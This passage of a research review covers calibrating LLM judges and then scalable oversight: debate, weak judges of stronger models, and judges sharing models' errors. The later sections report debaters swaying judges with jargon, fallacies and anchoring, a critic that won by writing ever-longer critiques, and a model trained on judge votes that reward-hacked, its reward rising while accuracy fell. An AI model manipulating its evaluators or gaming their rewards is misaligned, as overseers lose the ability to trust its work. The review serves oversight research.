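Testing the thresholds in a fixed order limits the chance of choosing one that passed only by luck. The procedure can choose a threshold whose true error rate is too high only if it wrongly passes the highest such threshold, and the chance of that is at most δ.

A cascade runs several judges in sequence, here Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. The procedure sets each judge's threshold using only the labelled pairs that the earlier judges passed on. With three judges, each test uses δ/3, so the chance that any of them misses the target is at most δ. If all three meet the target, their combined verdicts do too. Pairs that GPT-4-turbo also declines get no verdict and are left for people.

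The table shows results over 1,000 random splits of the data. "Target met" is the share of splits in which the accepted verdicts reached the target agreement.

| Method | TL;DR summaries, target 90%: coverage | Target met | Chatbot Arena, target 85%: coverage | Target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on every pair | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
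| GPT-4, threshold from the measured error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with the bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Using the upper bound instead of the measured error rate reduced coverage little or not at all. On Chatbot Arena, the two cheaper models made 82 percent of the accepted verdicts.

The savings depend on how many annotators the judge simulates. With five, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much on Chatbot Arena as asking GPT-4 once per pair. With one, it cost 0.66 times as much, and coverage fell only from 63.2 to 60.9 percent. At a target of 80 percent, a cascade with one simulated annotator covered 78 percent of pairs for 22 percent of GPT-4's cost. Replacing GPT-4 with a cheaper model lowered coverage to 68 percent and cost to 13 percent of GPT-4's.

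Passing a pair to one person doesn't guarantee the target either. Jung and colleagues collected three to five ratings for each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, 90 percent of raters backed the majority choice on pairs the cascade decided, compared with 82 percent on pairs it declined. A single reviewer would therefore match the majority on only about 82 percent of the declined pairs, so a team that wants 90 percent agreement needs several reviewers for each declined pair.

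### A cascade with current models

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of handover with GPT-6 Astra as the stronger judge. The first judge, JEV, is a commercial service that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. It costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12 for GPT-6.

With a threshold fixed in advance, the cascade sent 31 percent of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6. It was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41 percent of the cost. On two new sets of harder questions, JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. The cascade still matched GPT-6's accuracy, but it sent 74 percent of the pairs to GPT-6, so it saved only a quarter of the cost.

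JEV came close to GPT-6 when it could find the answer in the text, but fell behind when it had to work the answer out, as in mathematics and code. Its confidence usually dropped on those cases, but less reliably when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.76 in that situation, compared with 0.84 when the styles matched. A stronger judge can't correct errors that the first judge makes confidently, because it never receives those cases.

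A judge can also look for evidence before passing a case on. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), judges checked factual answers from memory, searched the web if unsure, and declined if still unsure. With an allowed error rate of 20 percent, Qwen3-14B accepted about 45 percent of its TriviaQA verdicts without searching.

### SCOPE

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a less demanding rule to accept more verdicts. To counter position bias, they average the judge's probability for reply A over both orders and compute its uncertainty from that average, p̄:

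s = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)].

This is 0 when the judge is certain and 0.69 when it is evenly split. SCOPE chooses the loosest threshold at which the labelled pairs satisfy

errors ≤ α × accepted verdicts − 1.

For α = 0.1, this allows 9 errors in 100 accepted verdicts, compared with 5 under the rule in *Trust or Escalate*. But SCOPE's guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over possible calibration sets, as does that of a conformal threshold for safety classifiers.

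In tests on 2,000 pairs per benchmark, half of them used for calibration, error rates averaged 9.7 to 9.9 percent. Llama-3.1-70B covered 54 percent of MT-Bench and 94 percent of RewardBench. Qwen2.5-14B covered only 11 percent of JudgeBench, which is harder. Calibrating on about 200 labels gave most of the coverage that 1,000 gave.

The proof of the guarantee has a gap because it treats a new case as interchangeable with the labelled ones, although SCOPE fits its threshold to the labelled cases alone. Suppose a judge is wrong half the time at every level of confidence. About once in 1,000 calibration sets, its ten most confident verdicts will all be right by chance, and SCOPE will accept some new verdicts. The error rate among those accepted verdicts will be 50 percent, not 10. The test results suggest that this matters little when confidence is informative, but the guarantee doesn't hold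 for every judge.

SCOPE covered up to 3.2 times as many MT-Bench pairs as *Trust or Escalate*, but the comparison was set up in a way that favours SCOPE. The two methods offer different guarantees. Badshah and colleagues also ran *Trust or Escalate* by counting the simulated annotators' votes, which gives only three levels of confidence, whereas Jung and colleagues averaged the annotators' probabilities.

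### Learning a better ranking

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, show that agreement with people doesn't always rise with the confidence from simulated annotators. They instead train a small neural network to rank verdicts, using pairs of cases where the judge agreed with people on one and disagreed on the other. The network should score the first case higher by at least a margin γ. A larger margin is harder to achieve on the training data but gives a tighter bound on ranking errors in new data, so they adjust γ during training.

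The network's inputs are the judge's probabilities given every subset of each annotator's examples. Five annotators with five examples each have 155 subsets, so the judge must run 155 times on each new case. The method also needs about 3,000 training examples per dataset, on top of the 500 for calibration.

Jin and colleagues set a target of 85 percent agreement and a 90 percent chance of meeting it. In a cascade ending with GPT-OSS-120B, the results were:

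| Dataset | Simulated annotators: coverage | Target met | Learned ranking: coverage | Target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% | 90.8% | 38.4% | 94.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 31.0% | 46.9% | 36.9% | 51.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 90.2% | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 45.8% | 73.6% | 47.6% | 79.2% |

The learned ranking helped throughout but fell well short of the guaranteed 90 percent on two datasets. Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to confidence scores that rank cases badly. But a bad ranking doesn't break the guarantee of fixed-order testing. It only makes the testing stop early, which lowers coverage, so something else in the set-up probably contributed.

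### Intervals for ratings

A judge that rates answers from 1 to 5 is rarely exactly right, so a range is more useful than a yes-or-no check. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the conformal argument used for safety classifiers. In the simplest version, a team measures the gap between the judge's rating and the human rating on 99 labelled answers and takes the 90th smallest. If that gap is 1.2, the range for a new answer is the judge's rating plus or minus 1.2. Ranges built this way contain the human rating at least 90 percent of the time on average.

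Sheng and colleagues tested nine versions, most of which let the interval's width vary with the judge's probabilities for the five ratings. With GPT-4o mini and the version they recommend most, the intervals contained the human rating of a summary close to 90 percent of the time. They were 0.7 points wide for consistency but 2.6 for coherence, about two thirds of the scale. On four reasoning datasets with about 200 examples each, the intervals contained the human rating only 84 to 86 percent of the time. Extending each interval so that it ended on possible ratings raised this to between 87 and 90 percent. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the shortfall came from having too few labels, but a conformal method should reach 90 percent on average with any number of labels, so this can't be the whole explanation.

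A team could accept ratings with narrow intervals and send the others to a person. However, the 90 percent rate applies to all the intervals together, and the narrow ones might contain the human rating less often. The team would have to check the accepted ratings separately before guaranteeing anything about them.

Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, combines intervals from three judges by averaging their endpoints, giving more weight to judges that have been more reliable. Averaging breaks the intervals' coverage guarantee, so the method uses a second labelled set to calculate how much to widen or narrow the averaged interval.

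The guarantees differ in what they promise and what they assume:

| Method | Promise | When it holds | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust or Escalate* | Accepted verdicts reach the target agreement | For at least 90% of calibration sets | Labelled and future cases are random draws from one source |
| Learned ranking | Same | Same | Same, with separate labels for training |
| SCOPE | Accepted verdicts stay within the target error rate | On average over calibration sets | Labelled and future cases are interchangeable, and confidence is informative |
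| Rating intervals | The interval contains the human rating | For 90% of cases, on average | Labelled and future cases are interchangeable |

### Ignorance and disagreement

Low confidence can mean that the judge doesn't know what experts would say, or that it knows they disagree. Suppose a judge gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.5 for two answers. For the first, 100 experts have already split evenly. For the second, the judge is sure that all experts agree but doesn't know what their verdict is. One more expert label would settle the second answer but add almost no information about the first.

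Lail separates the two with a standard formula:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement among experts + what one more label would reveal about their views.

Both answers have a total uncertainty of ln 2, or 0.69. Almost all of the first answer's uncertainty is disagreement among the experts, while all of the second's is ignorance. Each label is a sample of the experts' views, so collecting more labels gives a better estimate of how the experts split but can't change the split.

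To estimate each part, Lail treats the judge's prediction as a few labels. If a 60–40 prediction counts as five labels, three go to one side and two to the other. Five real labels for the first side then bring the total to 8 to 2. A regression on existing labels determines how many labels a prediction counts as.

Lail tested this with GPT-5.6-terra on 500 imaginary three-sided dice whose true odds were known, using rolls as labels. As the number of rolls grew, estimated ignorance fell from 0.19 to 0.05, while estimated disagreement stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true 0.89. The ignorance estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's actual error and only 0.08 with true disagreement.

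Using real votes from ChaosNLI, Lail chose a tenth of the items to receive extra labels. Choosing by ignorance removed 83 percent more error than choosing by total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well, because the regression gave nearly every prediction the same weight, equivalent to about five labels. The experiment doesn't show that the method identifies which items a judge understands poorly. A team may still want people to decide a case on which experts disagree, but more labels won't make the judge more certain about it.

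### When the guarantee fails

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tried a mild change, calibrating on replies from some chat models and testing on replies from others, and the cascade still met its targets in more than 90 percent of splits. Larger changes break the guarantees, as they do for recalibration maps. When Badshah and colleagues set SCOPE's threshold on RewardBench and used it on the harder MT-Bench, error rates were 16 to 19 percent instead of 10. When they set it on MT-Bench and used it on RewardBench, error rates were 4 to 5 percent, so the judge declined cases it could have decided.

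Wrong labels in the calibration set have a safer effect. Randomly flipping 5 percent of the labels made some correct verdicts look like errors, which cut Llama-3.1-70B's coverage of MT-Bench from 55 to 15 percent. Its true error rate also fell, to 5 percent.

A second failure comes from trying many thresholds, prompts or judges on the same labels and keeping the best. If each of 20 independent attempts has a 10 percent chance of wrongly passing, at least one will do so 88 percent of the time. The web-search method has this problem because it searches over many pairs of thresholds, but its proof covers only a pair chosen in advance. The paper also reports a version that divides δ by the number of pairs. With 10,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, a pair then needs at least 116 accepted verdicts, all of them correct, to establish an error rate below 10 percent, compared with 29 for a single pair. Setting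 the threshold on one labelled set and measuring the error once on another avoids the problem.

An average error rate can also hide a group that the judge handles badly. Suppose 900 of 1,000 accepted verdicts concern English text and 5 percent of them are wrong, while 100 concern Thai text and 40 percent are wrong. The overall error rate is 8.5 percent, which meets a 10 percent target despite the high error rate on Thai text. Separate thresholds would fix this, but each group then needs its own labels. Even if the labels show no errors, it takes 22 accepted verdicts from a group to be 90 percent sure that its error rate is below 10 percent.

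Li and colleagues found that with about 100 labels, choosing JEV's threshold by its measured accuracy carried a 45 percent risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Using a cautious lower bound cut the risk to about 5 percent, and setting a separate threshold for each kind of task cut it to under 1 percent.

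## Can confidence be checked when the judged model is more capable than its judge?

Guarantees about a judge's error rate require labels, and passing doubtful cases to a person works only if the person can settle them. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), these approaches stop working for the most capable models because the tasks that most need new methods of oversight are, by definition, those that people struggle to evaluate. Researchers call the problem of overseeing models on such tasks *scalable oversight*. Without labels from these tasks, no method can guarantee that a judge's confidence is right on them, as Afrin and Shihab proved for new tasks in general.

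### Three substitutes for missing labels

Researchers usually substitute a task whose answer they know but the judge doesn't. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people an unreliable chatbot as an assistant. People using the chatbot did much better than the chatbot alone and better than they did unaided. But the judge's disadvantage in such tests is often artificial. Someone who hasn't read a story lacks information but can follow an argument about it, whereas someone given a proof beyond their ability may not be able to follow it at all.

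Developers can also calibrate a judge on easier tasks, but its confidence may not stay reliable on harder ones, because judges miss more faults there. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), models looked for solutions to science problems that reached the right answer by a shortcut, without the reasoning the problem was meant to test. They missed shortcuts on problems they could not solve themselves. Suppose 20 percent of solutions to easy problems are faulty, and a judge passes every sound solution and 10 percent of the faulty ones. A solution that passes then has a 98 percent chance of being sound. If half of the solutions to hard problems are faulty, and the judge still passes every sound one but also passes half of the faulty ones, that chance falls to 67 percent.

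Later outcomes can be used to check a judge's confidence even when nobody can evaluate the work it judged. For example, a judge can state the chance that a software change will cause a failure within six months, and a developer can compute the Brier score when the six months are over. But this is slow, and changes that the judge rejected and nobody deployed have no outcomes to check. A developer needs about 300 outcomes without a failure to be 95 percent sure that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and by then may have replaced both the judge and the model it judges. A change with a security flaw that nobody discovers would also count as a success.

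### People as judges

Most of the experiments use *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable advisers argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, where a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

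In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), advisers argued about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The advisers were either people, most of them experienced debaters, or GPT-4. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions with GPT-4 Turbo as the adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued about COVID-19 before judges with mainstream or sceptical views. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules.

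| Advisers | Accuracy, one adviser | Accuracy, debate | Measure of calibration | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | 74% | 84% | ECE | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 80% | 78% | ECE | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 78% | 88% | Brier score | Higher | Lower |
| GPT-4o (2025) | 60% | 70% | Brier score | 0.335 | 0.231 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2026) | 49% | 58% | Mean confidence minus accuracy | 25 points | 10 points |

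The judges in the two older studies were fairly well calibrated after a debate. In Khan and colleagues' test, they were at least 75 percent confident on 65 percent of the questions and got 94 percent of those right. Their overall accuracy was 88 percent, so they must have got about 77 percent of the other questions right. They were underconfident on those, since their confidence was below 75 percent. Michael and colleagues also found underconfidence, except at the top of the scale. When judges of human debates were at least 95 percent confident, they were right 88 percent of the time. Flawed questions may explain part of that overconfidence, since the debaters' own ratings suggested that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5 percent.

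The newer results are less encouraging. Rahman and colleagues' judges had a better Brier score after debate than after consultancy, but always reporting 70 percent confidence, the average accuracy, would have scored 0.21, better than either. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, judges with a confidence of 75 or more after a debate were right only 74 percent of the time, and with a threshold of 85 they were right only 75 percent of the time. People in both studies rated their confidence from 0 to 100, although a guess between two answers is right half the time. Their ratings are not quite probabilities, so comparing debate with consultancy is safer than relying on the figure for either one alone.

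Verified quotations may be one reason for the difference. Khan and colleagues' debaters could quote the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were real. Claude Opus 4.5 had no such tool, so the judges had to decide which account of the facts to believe.

### Confidence when the judge is wrong

Mistaken judges became more confident after a debate, but by less than after consultancy, where they heard from a single adviser. Among Rahman and colleagues' judges with mainstream views, those who were wrong both before and after became 9.9 points more confident after a debate and 20.0 points more confident after consultancy.

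Carro and colleagues don't separate right from wrong verdicts in this way, but their results fit the same pattern. Consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell from 51 to 49 percent. Debate raised confidence from 58 to 68 and accuracy from 41 to 58 percent. The difference was largest among people who began with a false belief about the general topic. Their overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) rose from 19 to 40 points after consultancy and fell from 41 to 25 points after debate. These groups had only 32 and 45 people.

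Debaters can also win by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective puzzles. In most debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points toward the side using these manipulations, averaged over cases where it was right and cases where it was wrong. The researchers used only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so a randomly chosen one might have less effect. However, training a debater to win would also favor manipulations that work, and calibration measured on debates without them wouldn't account for their effect.

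### Weaker models as judges

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), older models such as GPT-3.5 judged arguments by Gemini 1.5 Pro on nine tasks. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy. But when the judge had all the information the debaters had, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

The study also included cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept a wrong choice as a right one, so their acceptance was almost no evidence that the answer was correct. In debate, judges accepted fewer wrong choices but also rejected more right ones. The study measured accuracy but not confidence.

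In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a simpler form of debate, in which a critic model agrees or disagrees with a proposed solution, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with five pairs of models. For three pairs, including Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in the share of correct ones it rejected. For the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before deployment, but comparing the critic with the judge requires problems with known answers.

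Carro and colleagues also used models as judges. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while the small Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72 to 48 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The stronger models probably knew most of the facts already, so the debates could not help them much.

The most direct evidence about training comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the share of favourable votes was the main part of the reward. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

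Without a critic, the reward rose while accuracy fell. The judge's average confidence rose too, because the reward was the share of votes, which also measures confidence. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer. Peak accuracy with the critic was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one and 77.3 percent when the reward came from the correct answers.

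A developer without the correct answers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, and the judge's rising confidence would suggest that training was still going well. Debate doesn't fully solve this, because the critic can also learn to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every case.

### When the judge shares the model's errors

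A judge can't find a mistake that it would make itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much the errors of two models overlap on multiple-choice questions. Their measure, CAPA, is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. If every question has k options and the models give the correct one average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, then

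chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).

Two models that are each right 80 percent of the time on four-option questions would agree by chance on about 65 percent of them (0.64 + 0.04/3). If they agree on 78 percent, their similarity is 0.37. A similarity of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy. Unlike a simple correlation of errors, this measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

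Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without reference answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them more, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflected accuracy, since better models also resembled the judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions.

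A judge calibrated on one model can be overconfident when it grades a new model whose mistakes it shares more often. Even if the two models are equally accurate, the judge accepts more of the new model's wrong answers, so its acceptances are right less often, though its confidence may stay the same. Adding judges may not help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a panel of three language models repeated 82 of 83 confident errors by another judge.

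More capable models also seem to make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those in its group from other developers, and found that mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. The models came from a public leaderboard and answered multiple-choice questions, so the trend may not hold for long written work or for the models of late 2026. The results on judging are also correlations, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to its judge without changing its abilities.

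### Does a test on checkable work carry over?

The case for weak but calibrated evaluators is that they can direct scarce expert attention. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and experts have time to check 100. If 30 of the wrong answers are among the 100 that the judge is least confident about, the experts will find 30 errors, compared with about 5 in a random sample. This requires only that the judge's confidence rank the answers usefully. The experts could also check a random sample of the confident verdicts. In this example, 50 checks would find about one error. That is too few checks to measure calibration precisely, but enough to notice if a fifth of the confident verdicts had become wrong.

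Michael and colleagues make a related argument for debate, where some questions may lead to arguments too complicated for the judge to resolve. A well-calibrated judge would then report uncertainty, which is much safer than confidently choosing the wrong answer. They add that their own judges were least reliable at high confidence, where reliability matters most.

The argument against is that both uses depend on experts who can settle the cases sent to them. When nobody can check the work, the only evidence about the judge comes from other work, and there are reasons to expect its confidence to be less reliable where checking is impossible. Judges miss more faults in problems beyond their ability. Li's judges accepted more failed software patches as the agents that wrote them improved. A 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, which Elasky and colleagues summarise, tested oversight in four games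 and found that it succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Elasky and colleagues treat the transfer of their own results from code and logic to less checkable work as an untested hypothesis.

The two positions agree that when experts can check the work, even slowly or at great expense, a few labels can show whether the judge's confidence still matches its accuracy. They disagree about whether, on work with no labels, a judge becomes less confident as problems move beyond its ability or keeps accepting wrong answers with the same confidence.

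Researchers could study this on checkable work by calibrating a judge on easy problems and measuring how its calibration changes as the problems get harder and the judged models get stronger. Michael and colleagues provide a little evidence of this kind. Their judges were better calibrated after debates between skilled people than after debates between copies of GPT-4, but with a single adviser, it made no difference whether the adviser was a skilled person or GPT-4. However, the debates were about stories that the judges could have understood by reading them.
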